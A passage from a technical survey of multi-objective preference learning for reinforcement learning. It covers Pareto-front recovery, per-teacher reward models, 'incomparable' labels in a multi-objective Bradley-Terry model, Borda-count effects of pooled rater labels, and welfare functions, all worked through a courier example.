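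A developer could also combine the two kinds of question, using labels for each objective to learn the returns once, then asking each user a smaller number of overall questions to learn their weights. The overall labels would show how much of one objective a user would give up for another, which the separate labels leave undetermined.

### Why one person's labels do not recover the Pareto front

Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, make a much stronger claim for overall labels, but their proof does not establish it. They claim that, for m objectives, about m·log(1/δ)/ε² comparisons are enough to recover the Pareto front to within ε. For two objectives, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, that is about 600 comparisons, ignoring constants.

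In the proof, logistic regression fits the labels using the difference between the two runs' returns as input, so the agent must already know the returns. The algorithm also requires known transitions. An agent that knows both can compute the Pareto front without asking anyone for preferences, because the front doesn't depend on a person's weights.

The regression estimates a single weight vector, which generally picks out one point on the front. For equal weights, that point is balanced. Cherukuri and Lala try to recover the rest by repeating the regression on different subsets of the data and combining the estimates into a cone of possible weights. But if all the labels reflect one person's weights, these estimates differ only because of noise. The cone then narrows as labels accumulate, so more data can shrink the recovered part of the front.

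The courier example is a counterexample to the theorem. Under the theorem, for every policy on the true front, the agent should recover a policy with nearly the same score under the estimated weights. With enough labels from a person who weights the objectives equally, the agent recovers only the balanced policy, which scores 7. The fast and careful policies are also on the front but score 6, so the error stays near 1 however many labels the person gives.

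The stated rate doesn't follow from the proof either. To estimate the weights to within ε, the proof requires the error in the regression's loss to be at most about ε². By the proof's own bound, this takes m·log(1/δ)/ε⁴ comparisons, or 60,000 instead of 600. A lower bound in the same paper is meant to show that the stated rate is the best possible, but it relies on two problems that have identical returns and differ only in the person's weights. Both problems have the same front, so the lower bound can't show how many labels it takes to recover a front.

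Their regret formula has a similar flaw. It subtracts the return of the policy played from the maximum return on the front, but these returns are vectors, and a set such as (10, 2), (7, 7) and (2, 10) has no maximum. Applying the person's weights would give scalarized regret, and using the Pareto gap would give Pareto regret.

A repaired theorem would concern one person's weights. Suppose the known return differences vary enough in every direction. An analysis like that of Zhu and colleagues then shows that about

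κ² · (m + log(1/δ)) / ε²

comparisons estimate the weights to within ε, up to a constant that depends on coverage. The best policy for the estimated weights loses at most ε times the length of the largest difference between two return vectors. For the courier that length is 11.3, so an error of 0.01 in the weights costs at most 0.11 points. This is a useful guarantee for one user, but it says nothing about how well the agent would serve users with other weights.

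The paper's experiments fit this reading. In a simulated thermostat task with two objectives, ordinary logistic regression had a weight error of 0.139 and produced only one policy. Cherukuri and Lala's method had an error of 0.136 and produced several policies, with a spread of 0.33. Choosing weights at random, without any labels, gave a spread of 4.50.

### Separate feedback streams in practice

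*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) collects a separate stream of labels from each teacher, partly because teachers may have different expertise. For example, a non-expert can judge whether a robot put an object in the right place, but judging long-term wear may require an expert.

Each teacher weights the environment's reward components, such as forward speed, jump height and energy use, differently. LEMUR trains a separate neural network on each teacher's labels to predict these components. Labels given only under the teacher's own weights would constrain just one weighted sum of the components, so LEMUR uses randomly chosen weights close to the teacher's own for each question. This adapts the approach of Mu and colleagues.

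The agent first explores without labels to collect varied runs for the teachers to compare. It then alternates between updating the reward models and training six policies, each with different weights on the teachers' fitted rewards. Whenever a reward model changes, the agent recalculates the rewards for its stored experience. After training, each user can choose the policy that suits them best.

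Adikari and colleagues tested LEMUR on four simulated control tasks, mainly with two scripted teachers who had conflicting goals. An agent that fitted a single reward model to the pooled labels made little progress. They also compared LEMUR with Pb-MORL by hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible returns a set of policies dominates. LEMUR's hypervolume was 62% higher on a hopping robot task and within one standard deviation of Pb-MORL's on the other three. The Pb-MORL agent pooled labels from both teachers, although its theory assumes only one, so this comparison mainly tests the value of keeping each teacher's labels separate.

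By default, each scripted teacher gave 3,900 labels. On a simulated running robot, 260 labels per teacher were enough to learn policies that Adikari and colleagues call adequate, and performance remained reasonable when they flipped up to 15% of the labels.

In another small test, two human teachers compared video clips of the running robot. One was told to favour fast movement and the other calm, low-effort movement. Each labelled 200 pairs of 50-step clips in under 30 minutes. Training on the first teacher's labels alone produced long, bounding strides, and training on the second's alone produced a low crouch. LEMUR learned a set of policies that included a compromise between the two.

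The teachers in this test were authors on the paper, and Adikari and colleagues present the test only as evidence of feasibility. Each teacher followed one instruction, so the test doesn't show whether a single person can judge speed and effort separately on the same runs.

The evidence for LEMUR is experimental, and the theorems discussed so far cover little of the method. Fitting one reward model per teacher resembles the m separate Bradley-Terry problems above, so the same label count would apply if the rewards were linear in known features and the data had good coverage. But LEMUR uses neural networks and maximises the fitted rewards without pessimism. Its policy training has no comparable guarantee. The exchange-rate problem also remains. A teacher who labels more consistently will tend to have larger fitted rewards, so weighting the two teachers equally will favour that teacher's goal.

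## Letting people answer that two options cannot be compared

The methods above learn about separate objectives by asking harder questions, such as which run is better under stated weights. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, keep the simple question of which run is better overall, but also let the person call the two runs equal or say that they can't be compared. With two objectives, these answers can in principle reveal both returns, except for which return belongs to which objective and the scale of the conflict between them, but they can't reveal all the returns when there are three or more objectives.

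### Why a rational person might decline to choose

Standard utility theory assumes completeness, which means that for any two options, a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Together with transitivity, this puts all options in a single ranking with possible ties, which is why one hidden score can describe the person's goal.

The economist Robert Aumann argued in 1962 that completeness is too strong an assumption to describe economic behaviour. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) recounts that he dropped it, kept the other axioms of expected utility, and showed that some utility function still agrees with the person's preferences, though it also ranks pairs that the person leaves unranked. In 2004, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok represented such a person by several utility functions, where the person prefers one option to another only if all the functions agree.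 If the courier's user has one function for speed and one for safety, they prefer balanced to poor but have no preference between fast and careful. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) mentions economic examples in which the decision maker is a group of agents, each with its own utility function.

Being unable to compare two runs is different from judging them equal. Suppose one run is fast and the other is careful, and the fast run is then made slightly faster. A person who judged the two equal should now prefer the fast run. A person who found them incomparable can still decline to choose, even though they prefer the improved fast run to the original.

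Developers often treat unranked pairs as errors and discard them, which removes evidence about where objectives conflict. Experiments have found that people put off choices more often when the options conflict. But a person may also decline to rank a pair because the question was unclear or the clips left out something important, and the label doesn't show the reason. Drago and colleagues study only refusals that come from conflict.

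### What a choice model with four labels should do

Let g₁, …, g_m be the first run's gains over the second on the m objectives. Fast against careful has gains of (8, −8). A choice model turns these gains into probabilities for four labels: better, worse, equal and incomparable. Drago and colleagues ask that the most likely label be:

- "better" when the first run is far ahead on every objective by the same amount
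- "worse" when it is far behind on every objective by the same amount
- "equal" when the gains are all close to zero
- "incomparable" when it is far ahead on some objectives and equally far behind on the others.

These conditions are weak because they cover only certain extreme cases and the point of no difference, but they still rule out a property that makes ordinary preference learning manageable.

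In maximum likelihood, the loss for a label is minus the logarithm of its predicted probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model with linear utility, this loss is convex in the weights, so an optimiser that can't improve its fit by small changes has found the best fit. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, every model that meets the four conditions has at least one label whose loss is not convex in the gains.

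For two objectives, the proof uses a line of possible gains. At one end, the first run is much faster than the second and less safe by the same amount. In the middle, the two runs do not differ. At the other end, the first run is much slower and safer by the same amount. Suppose the loss for every label were convex along this line.

1. "Incomparable" is the most likely of four labels at both ends, so its probability there exceeds 1/4 and its loss stays finite. A convex function that levels off at both ends of a line must be constant. "Incomparable" therefore has the same probability p everywhere on the line.
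2. "Equal" must be more likely than p in the middle and less likely than p at the ends. If its probability approached a positive number at either end, convexity would make it at least as likely there as in the middle. It must therefore approach zero at both ends.
3. "Better" and "worse" then share the remaining 1 − p at each end. Each must be less likely than p, and p is below 1/2 because "equal" beats it in the middle, so neither can approach zero. By the argument in step 1, both are constant too.
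4. If three of the four probabilities are constant, so is the fourth. "Equal" then has probability zero everywhere, although it should be the most likely label in the middle.

### The multi-objective Bradley-Terry model

Drago and colleagues propose a model that gives each label a score:

score(better) = (g₁ + … + g_m) / 2

score(worse) = −(g₁ + … + g_m) / 2

score(equal) = α

score(incomparable) = γ · √(sum over objectives of (g_i − average gain)²) + β

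The probability of a label is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all four labels. The square root measures conflict, or how far the gains differ from one another. The parameter γ sets how strongly the person reacts to conflict, while α and β set how readily they say "equal" or "incomparable" in general. The model meets the four conditions if α is positive, β is zero or negative, and γ exceeds a threshold that is 0 for two objectives and 0.31 for three. With one objective and no "incomparable" label, the model becomes Davidson's 1970 model of ties. Removing "equal" as well gives the Bradley-Terry model.

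The sum has no weights because each gain is measured by how much it matters to the person. Someone who cares more about safety has larger safety gains for the same pair of runs.

This example uses α = 0.5, β = −0.5 and γ = 0.1. When fast is compared with careful, the gains of (8, −8) sum to zero, so "better" and "worse" both score 0. The conflict is √128 = 11.3, so "incomparable" scores 0.1 × 11.3 − 0.5 = 0.63, and "equal" scores 0.5. The exponentials of the four scores, in that order, are 1, 1, 1.88 and 1.65, which sum to 5.53. Dividing each by this sum gives the first row of the table.

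Compared with the poor option, the balanced option has gains of (2, 2), which sum to 4, and there is no conflict. The scores are 2 for "better", −2 for "worse", 0.5 for "equal" and −0.5 for "incomparable", so "better" has a probability of 7.39/9.78 = 76%.

| Runs compared | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and careful | 18% | 18% | 30% | 34% |
| Balanced and poor | 76% | 1% | 17% | 6% |
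| Balanced and fast | 47% | 6% | 28% | 18% |
| Balanced and balanced | 23.5% | 23.5% | 39% | 14% |

In section 5, overall labels could not distinguish the first row from the last. When people can answer "incomparable", the probability that they do is 34% in one row and 14% in the other. With about 80 labels on each pair, that difference would be three standard errors.

The same two rows show why the loss isn't convex. The loss for an "incomparable" label is 1.08 at gains of (8, −8) and (−8, 8), but 1.95 at their midpoint, (0, 0). A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The label is evidence that the runs conflict, but it doesn't show which run was faster.

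The model differs from Aumann's idea in that a person can clearly prefer a run that doesn't win on every objective. With the parameters above, if one run is 20 points faster and 1 point less safe, the person is more than 99.9% likely to call it "better". When gains and losses are large, "incomparable" is the most likely label only if the larger of the two is less than about 1.33 times the smaller, so this person is willing to make most trade-offs.

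A larger γ makes the person answer "incomparable" more often. As γ approaches 0.71 with two objectives, "incomparable" becomes the most likely label for nearly every large conflict. Above 0.71, the model can also predict "incomparable" when one run is better than the other on one objective and equal on the other objective, which makes little sense. With three objectives, γ must lie between 0.31 and 0.61 to avoid this problem and still meet the four conditions.

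With four or more objectives, no value of γ does both. Suppose there are four objectives, with γ = 0.7 and β = −0.5, and one run is 10 points better than another on one objective and equal on the rest. "Better" scores 5 and "incomparable" scores 5.6, although the first run is not worse on any objective. The formula measures how much the gains differ in size, even when none is negative.

### How many comparisons the fit needs

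For their estimation bounds, Drago and colleagues assume linear utility for each objective, with d known features. The agent must then estimate m·d weights and the three other parameters from N independent comparisons. Let R bound the size of every parameter and Λ the length of any feature difference. If the agent finds the parameters with the lowest loss, then with probability at least 1 − δ

KL(true labels, predicted labels) ≤ Õ( R · Λ · m^1.5 · d · √(log(1/δ)/N) )

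where the KL divergence is an average over the pairs that the person sees. If the person doesn't follow the model exactly, the bound gains a term for how far the best version of the model is from their behaviour. The theorem covers any number of objectives as stated. However, its proof relies on a lemma that covers only two or three, with γ no larger than the upper limits above.

The appendix gives explicit constants, so the bound can be calculated for the courier, with speed and safety as the two features, R = 1, Λ = 11.3 and δ = 0.05. An agent that gives each label a probability of 25% has a divergence of at most log 4 = 1.39. The theorem guarantees a smaller divergence only after about 220,000 comparisons, and the bound falls to 0.1 only after about 51 million. Even then, the predicted probabilities may be off by up to 22 percentage points on average.

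Because the loss isn't convex, the agent may find only a local optimum, a fit that no small change improves. The bound for a local optimum has an extra term:

2 · γ · R · Λ · √(md) · (share of comparisons labelled incomparable)

Collecting more data does not shrink this term. Suppose half of the courier's comparisons are between fast and careful and half between balanced and poor, so that people answer "incomparable" about 20% of the time. The extra term is then 0.91, and the bound cannot fall below that. The guarantee gets weaker as people use the new label more, even though that label provides the information about conflict. Since this is an upper bound, a particular local optimum may be much better. With two objectives, incomparable pairs count against the agent only when it is wrong about which run does relatively better on which objective.

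The agent can also avoid the extra term when there are two objectives, where the conflict is |g₁ − g₂|/√2. If the agent guesses, for every incomparable pair, which run has the advantage on the first objective relative to the second, the absolute value becomes linear and the loss convex. The agent can solve one convex problem for each consistent set of guesses and keep the best answer. With 1,000 incomparable labels, this means at most 1,000 problems for two features, but the limit rises above 10^21 for ten, so the method works only when there are few features. Drago and colleagues leave open whether an efficient method exists for three objectives.

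### What the labels can and cannot identify

Accurate predictions don't guarantee that the agent has learned the right utilities. The model's label probabilities depend only on the sum of the gains and the amount of conflict, so different utilities can give every pair the same probabilities.

The labels always identify the sum, apart from a constant that doesn't affect comparisons. They identify the conflict only up to scale, since doubling γ and halving the conflict has no effect on any probability. Drago and colleagues therefore fix γ at a chosen value before fitting. The remaining uncertainty depends on the number of objectives:

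- With two objectives, the labels determine both utilities except for their names. They don't show which one is speed and which is safety, but a designer can probably tell by inspecting them.
- With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of utilities fit equally well. They are related by rotations and reflections that leave the sum unchanged.

For example, suppose the courier has a third objective, quietness, and one run is 6 points faster than another but equal on safety and quietness. Its gains are (6, 0, 0). Gains of (−2, 4, 4) have the same sum and the same conflict, so they produce the same label probabilities, even though the run is now slower instead of at least as good on every objective. If the agent transforms the gains of every pair in the same way, no comparison can reveal the error.

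With 10 features, these results also require pairs with at least 55 suitably different feature differences, compared with 10 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward. Separating β from the effect of conflict also requires two feature differences that lie along the same line but have different lengths. Showing the person some pairs with identical features meets this requirement, because conflict can't cause "incomparable" labels on those pairs.

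### Choosing the scale of conflict

The choice of γ may look like a technical detail, but it affects which policies the agent finds. Suppose the true value is 0.1 and the agent has unlimited data. The learned returns are then as follows, ignoring constants and with the objectives correctly named:

| Policy | True (speed, safety) | Learned with γ = 0.2 | Learned with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | (10, 2) | (8, 4) | (6.8, 5.2) |
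| Balanced | (7, 7) | (7, 7) | (7, 7) |
| Careful | (2, 10) | (4, 8) | (5.2, 6.8) |
| Poor | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |

With γ = 0.2, the agent switches from balanced to fast at a speed weight of 3/4 rather than 5/8, so a user with a speed weight of 0.7 gets balanced instead of fast and loses 0.6 points. With γ = 0.5, balanced appears to beat fast on both objectives, so the agent never offers fast or careful.

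Setting γ too low causes a different problem. At γ = 0.05, the fast policy has learned returns of (14, −2). The policy from section 4 with speed 10 and safety 0 has learned returns of (15, −5), so an agent that maximises learned speed would choose it over the fast policy. This is why the guarantees require the chosen γ to be at least the true one. Someone who doesn't know the true value could use the upper limit of 0.71, but in this example the agent would then find only the balanced policy.

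### Which guarantees carry over to policies

The learned and true utilities always have the same best policy for the sum of the objectives. For other policies, suppose the learned utilities produce exactly the right label probabilities and the chosen γ is not too low.

With two objectives, every policy that is best for some weighting of the learned returns is also best for some weighting of the true ones. It is therefore Pareto optimal as long as both true weights are positive. The reverse holds if γ is exactly right. Otherwise, the agent may miss part of the Pareto front, as in the table. When γ = 0.5, varying the learned speed weight from 0 to 1 covers true weights only from 0.4 to 0.6.

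With three objectives, policies are still Pareto optimal if their weights are nearly equal, meaning within a distance of 0.41 from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). This region includes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) but not (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Outside it, another policy may be better on all three objectives. If the chosen γ is correct, that policy's advantage on at least one objective is at most a quarter of the largest range of any objective, or 2 points for a range of 8. Drago and colleagues construct examples showing that this limit can't be improved in general. Choosing a γ at least twice the true one removes this loss, but the agent then explores a smaller part of the front. For more than three objectives, the theorem covers only the region of nearly equal weights, which shrinks as objectives are added.

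A Pareto optimal policy can still be wrong for the user. In the example with quietness, suppose a user requests weights of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). An agent that has learned the transformed utilities returns the policy that is best for true weights of about (0.07, 0.47, 0.47). The user wanted mainly speed, but this policy gives speed almost no weight. The guarantee still holds because, like Pareto regret, it doesn't measure how well a policy suits a particular user.

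A further result combines the estimation bound with these guarantees for two or three objectives. The error in Pareto optimality shrinks only as N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. The bound for a local optimum again includes a part that never shrinks. This bound also grows with 1/√ω, where ω is the lowest probability of any label on any pair in the data. When the balanced option is compared with the poor one, the label "worse" has a probability of 1.4%, which gives a factor of 8.5. Near-certain answers therefore make the bound looser, much as kappa does in earlier sections, although the bound on predictions does not include this factor. Drago and colleagues say that several steps of the proof are loose and that the rate may improve.

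### What is missing

All of these results concern a fixed set of independent comparisons. Drago and colleagues don't bound regret for an agent that chooses which runs to show.

The agent must also know the number of objectives. A designer who counts speed and safety but overlooks quietness would fit a two-objective model to a person who has three, and the guarantee that the utilities are correct apart from names and scale would no longer apply. Drago and colleagues suggest choosing the number by testing predictions on held-out comparisons. However, finding the smallest number of utilities that reproduces a given set of rankings is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

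The paper does not test the model on people. Its appendix describes an experiment on a 5-by-5 grid with 5,000 comparisons from a simulated expert who followed the model exactly. The agent also knew the correct γ. With two objectives, reaching a target cell and staying in the top row, the agent recovered both rewards closely, apart from constants. With a third objective, avoiding cells next to obstacles, the recovered rewards showed the kind of mixing that the theory predicts. Part of the obstacle penalty appeared in the other two rewards, and the reward for the top row became positive at the target.

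## Combining comparisons from people who want different things

When people with different goals label the courier's runs, developers typically put all the labels into one dataset and fit one reward. This resolves the disagreements by a rule that nobody chose. If developers record who gave each label, they can choose the rule openly, but they need more labels and have to defend their choice.

### What a pooled reward ranks first

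Suppose 60% of the raters weight speed at 0.9 and safety at 0.1, and the other 40% weight speed at 0.1 and safety at 0.9. All raters choose with logistic noise, and every pair of policies appears equally often. The last two columns show how often each policy wins its comparisons, first without the poor policy and then with it.

| Policy | Score, 60% group | Score, 40% group | Average score | Wins, three policies | Wins, four policies |
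|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 9.2 | 2.8 | 6.64 | 57% | 59% |
| Balanced | 7 | 7 | 7 | 54% | 66% |
| Careful | 2.8 | 9.2 | 5.36 | 38% | 41% |
| Poor | 5 | 5 | 5 | – | 34% |

Among the first three policies, fast beats balanced by 54.6% to 45.4% and careful by 60% to 40% in the pooled labels, but balanced has the highest average score. The labels understate how much the smaller group dislikes fast. That group prefers balanced to fast by 4.2 points and chooses it 98.5% of the time, while the larger group prefers fast by only 2.2 points and still chooses it 90% of the time.

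Adding poor as an option reverses the order. Balanced beats poor in 88% of comparisons, while fast beats poor in only 63%, so balanced now has the most wins. No rater's opinion of fast or balanced has changed, and every rater thinks poor is worse than balanced.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to pooled labels always ranks options by their Borda count, a voting score equal to the average probability of beating the other options. The best fit matches each option's predicted number of wins to its actual number, apart from a small correction for the penalty on large scores. An option's predicted wins rise with its fitted score, so ranking options by fitted score gives the same order as ranking them by actual wins.

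The theorem covers any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the day or the instructions the rater received. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but the students who need the grant lose a lot.

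The theorem also assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random. Pairs that the developer shows more often count for more. With all four policies in the dataset, the fitted reward ranks fast first again once the fast-balanced pair appears more than about three times as often as each of the other pairs. How the developer samples runs can therefore decide the winner, however many labels there are. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, also follows the Borda count.

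The check on individual pairs from section 2 would detect the failure. With four policies, the fitted model predicts that the balanced policy beats the fast one 55% of the time, but the balanced policy wins only 45% of the time. This shows that one score can't explain the labels, though it doesn't show why.

### Can pooled labels recover the average?

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* also states that nobody can learn the raters' average reward from anonymous comparisons. For example, if all raters were alike and scored fast 0.18 points above balanced, they would choose fast 54.6% of the time, just as the mixed group does. Fast would then have the higher average score, but in the mixed group balanced does.

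Linear utility partly solves this problem because the logistic curve is nearly straight around zero, so on close pairs each rater affects the pooled result in proportion to how much they care. If two runs differ in the same direction as the fast and balanced runs, but by a tenth as much, the pooled labels favour the faster run 49.1% of the time. They therefore rank it lower, as the average score does. But distinguishing 49.1% from 50% at two standard errors takes about 14,000 labels, and the method works only if a one-point difference affects everyone's choices equally strongly.

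In *The Sign Estimator*, El Gadarri, Aouad and Farias (2025) replace the usual loss with one that measures only whether the model predicts which option wins. They prove that this recovers the order of average utilities under what they call mild assumptions. The courier's raters must violate those assumptions, because a majority chooses fast over balanced. A model that correctly predicts every majority choice therefore ranks fast first, which does not match the order of average utilities.

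### Finding out who disagrees

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that it can be impossible to identify the types of rater behind anonymous labels when each rater compares only one pair, even with infinitely many raters and linear utility. For example, if half the raters have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if all the raters tossed coins.

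Asking each rater to pick the best of three options can solve the problem. Suppose three runs earn (10, 2), (6, 6) and (2, 10), and half the raters have weights of (0.75, 0.25) and half (0.25, 0.75). The raters split evenly on every pair of runs, just as they would if they all had weights of (0.5, 0.5). But when they see all three runs at once, only 12% pick (6, 6), compared with 33% of raters with weights of (0.5, 0.5).

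Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from econometrics. One choice among three options per rater identifies the whole distribution of weights if:

- the options' features vary in every direction around zero
- the options that raters see don't depend on their type
- the distribution of weights doesn't have very heavy tails.

The result holds for unlimited data and doesn't establish how many raters are enough. In a test with three simulated personality types, two of them exact opposites, each rater gave one label. The training method alternated between estimating each rater's type and training one model per type. For the two opposite types, the best model predicted 58% of choices correctly when raters saw three options, compared with 52% and 55% when they saw two. The third option therefore improved accuracy, but left it well below the 76% and 77% reached by models trained with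 the types known.

Another solution is to collect many labels from each rater. Each rater's weights can then be estimated separately if that rater's comparisons vary in all d features, which takes at least d different comparisons per person. With thousands of features, few raters would label enough comparisons.

Asking the same person the same question twice takes less work, but it shows only how much of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between people. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, compare how often two different raters disagree about a pair with how often one rater gives different answers about it. The gap between the two rates is due to lasting disagreement between people. When the courier's raters compare fast with careful, two different raters disagree 48% of the time, but the same rater gives different answers only 0.3% of the time.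 If every rater instead chose fast at random with a probability of 60% each time, both figures would be 48%.

A gap this large would show up in a few dozen repeated questions, but measuring lasting disagreement precisely takes many more. On the 0 to 1 scale that Saravanan and colleagues use, their bound requires about 3,500 repeated questions and 14,000 single labels to estimate it for one pair to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The method also assumes that, given the rater's type, the second answer is independent of the first. If raters remember their first answer and repeat it, random choices will look like firm opinions. Repeated questions also can't identify people who would have declined to choose; that requires an option to abstain, like the "incomparable" label in section 6.

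Better information about the raters does not remove the conflict between them. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) presents an impossibility result for aligning a language model with diverse preferences through a single reward, and illustrates it with a model that follows the majority and ignores a minority. In the courier example, a single reward could express a compromise by weighting the groups equally, which leads to the balanced option and leaves each group 2.2 points below its best. But a reward fitted to pooled labels need not match those weights, and no amount of data could produce a policy that gives both groups their best.

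### One reward for each party

If the developer knows who gave each label, the simplest method is to fit one reward per person or group, but each reward then has only a fraction of the labels behind it. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, reduce this problem by assuming that each group's reward is linear in d known features and depends only on k combinations of those features, which are the same for every group. Here k is much smaller than d. The agent learns these combinations from everyone's labels and then learns how each group weights them.

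The method next builds a set of plausible rewards for each party and scores every policy by its lowest plausible welfare, as the pessimistic agent in section 3 does for one person. Welfare here means a single number computed from all the parties' values. The three main choices are:

- utilitarian welfare, the average value
- Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the values
- egalitarian welfare, the lowest value.

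With G parties and N comparisons from each, the theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ

welfare lost ≤ constant · C · √( (k² + d·k²·log d / G + log(G/δ)) / N )

Here C measures how well the data cover the best policy for the party with the worst coverage. The same bound holds for all three welfare functions, so it doesn't show that any of them is statistically harder than the others.

The table shows how estimating separate rewards affects the number of labels each party must give for the same error. It omits constants and coverage and uses δ = 0.05 and k = 3. Its entries are multiples of 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error in the estimated rewards.

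| Problem | Separate fit for each party | Shared representation | One reward, if all parties agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 features, 24 parties | 30 | 44 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 features, 1,000 parties | 1,010 | 81 | 1.0 |

In the larger problem, sharing reduces the labels per party by a factor of 12, but the method still needs about 80 times as many labels as it would if everyone wanted the same thing. In the smaller problem, the bound is worse for the shared method than for separate fits. But Zhong and colleagues used the smaller problem's dimensions in their simulation, and the shared method did better than separate fits at every sample size, so the bound is too loose to predict which method does better there. Methods that pooled the labels still had a substantial loss no matter how many labels they had.

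Several conditions limit the saving. The theorem requires N to be much larger than d + log(G/δ), so with 1,000 features each party must still give well over 1,000 labels. The parties' weights must also differ enough collectively to reveal all k combinations. Kappa doesn't appear in the bound because the bound assumes a fixed range of rewards, which puts kappa's effect in the unstated constant. C is measured without a reference policy, which can make it much larger (section 3). Zhong and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order C√(k/N). Even with an unlimited number of parties, their upper bound is √k times larger than the lower bound.

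They also prove that the policy chosen for Nash welfare is approximately Pareto efficient. No other deterministic policy could make one party better off by a factor of 1 + τ without making another worse off, where τ is at most about G times the bound above on lost welfare and G is the number of parties. The factor G appears because raising one party's value by 1% raises the geometric mean of all G values by only about (1/G)%. With 1,000 parties, reducing the guaranteed τ to the current bound on lost welfare would take a million times as many labels.

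As in section 4, efficiency alone is a weak guarantee, because a robot that always runs fast is efficient. Any protection for the 40% group has to come from the welfare function.

Zhong and colleagues extend the method to comparisons of trajectories. They use a von Neumann winner (explained in section 10) for parties whose preferences are cyclic, because no reward can represent such preferences.

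### The case for each welfare function

For the courier's two groups, all three welfare functions choose balanced if each group counts equally. They can also disagree. Suppose a dispatcher and the residents of a street must choose between three delivery plans:

| Plan | Dispatcher | Residents | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 2 | **7.5** | 5.1 | 2 | 4 |
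| B | 10 | 4 | 7 | **6.3** | 4 | **3** |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | **6** | 7 |

Utilitarian welfare chooses plan A. It is appealing because a point counts the same whoever gains it, and someone equally likely to be in either party would expect the most from this plan. But plan A leaves the residents with almost nothing.

Plan C is best under egalitarian welfare because it does the most for whoever is worst off. Compared with plan B, it gives the residents 2 more points and the dispatcher 4 fewer. Under this rule, even the smallest gain for the residents outweighs any loss to the dispatcher, as long as his score stays above theirs.

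Plan B has the highest Nash welfare because this measure depends on proportional changes. Moving from A to B lowers the dispatcher's value by 23% and doubles the residents' value. Moving from B to C lowers his by 40% and raises theirs by 50%, which isn't quite enough to offset his loss.

Chidambaram and colleagues use a fourth rule, shown in the last column. It minimises the largest regret, meaning the furthest any party falls below its own best plan. The party with the largest regret is not necessarily the worst off overall. In their test on polling data from four countries, the largest regret was 1.73 with this rule and 3.18 with ordinary DPO on pooled labels.

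All four rules compare one party's points with another's, but rewards fitted to separate sets of labels have no common scale (section 5). If the residents labelled three times as sharply, their fitted values would be 6, 12 and 18, even though they still cared about the same things. The utilitarian choice would then move from plan A to plan C, and the egalitarian choice from C to B.

Nash welfare would still choose B, because multiplying one party's values by a constant multiplies every plan's product by the same amount. According to Zhong and colleagues, it is the only rule in a standard family of welfare functions with this property. However, its choice depends on where zero is set, which comparisons don't determine either. Adding 20 to every value in the table changes the Nash choice from B to A. The larger the added constant, the more closely Nash welfare follows the average. The theorem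 requires the developer to add a constant large enough to make all possible rewards positive, and Zhong and colleagues note that different constants may lead to different policies.

One remedy is to measure each party's gain over a fallback, such as what happens if the parties reach no agreement. This version of the Nash rule doesn't depend on the scale or zero point used for each party. But someone has to choose the fallback, and a party that does well under it has a stronger claim to keep what it has.

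A developer could instead combine only rankings, without measuring strength of preference, but this runs into Arrow's impossibility theorem. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, covers the theorem alongside the Borda count. The theorem applies to rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences and ranks each pair without regard to the other options, it must copy one person's ranking. The Borda count does take the other options into account when ranking a pair, which is why adding the poor option could change the order of the fast and balanced ones.

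Dividing people into parties is also a value judgment. Zhong and colleagues weight all parties equally and take the list of parties as given. If the developer splits the residents into two parties with the same values, plan A's average falls to 5.7, below the 6 of plans B and C. Such a split doesn't affect egalitarian welfare, but that measure gives a party of one person the same protection as a party of thousands.

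### When raters label strategically

Every bound so far assumes that people label honestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives people a reason to label dishonestly. Suppose the 60% group learns that balanced is about to win among the four policies. Its members could claim that poor always beats balanced and answer all other questions honestly. Balanced's share of wins would fall from 66% to 48%, and fast would win with 59%. Each member of the larger group would gain 2.2 points, each member of the smaller group would lose 4.2, and the average score would fall from 7 to 6.64.

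Recording each party's identity doesn't prevent this. Under utilitarian welfare, the residents could label as sharply as people who cared three times as much. The agent would then choose plan C, giving the residents 6 points instead of 2 but lowering the true average from 7.5 to 6. Such exaggeration doesn't work under Nash welfare, but the residents could give plan C the highest geometric mean by claiming that plan B is worth only 3 to them instead of 4. Under egalitarian welfare, the dispatcher could get the agent to choose plan B by pretending that plan C is worth only 3 to him.

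Zhong and colleagues say their guarantees assume non-strategic feedback. They cite *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), which shows that methods like theirs need not be strategyproof, meaning a rater may gain by lying, and analyses the trade-off between honest labels and high welfare.

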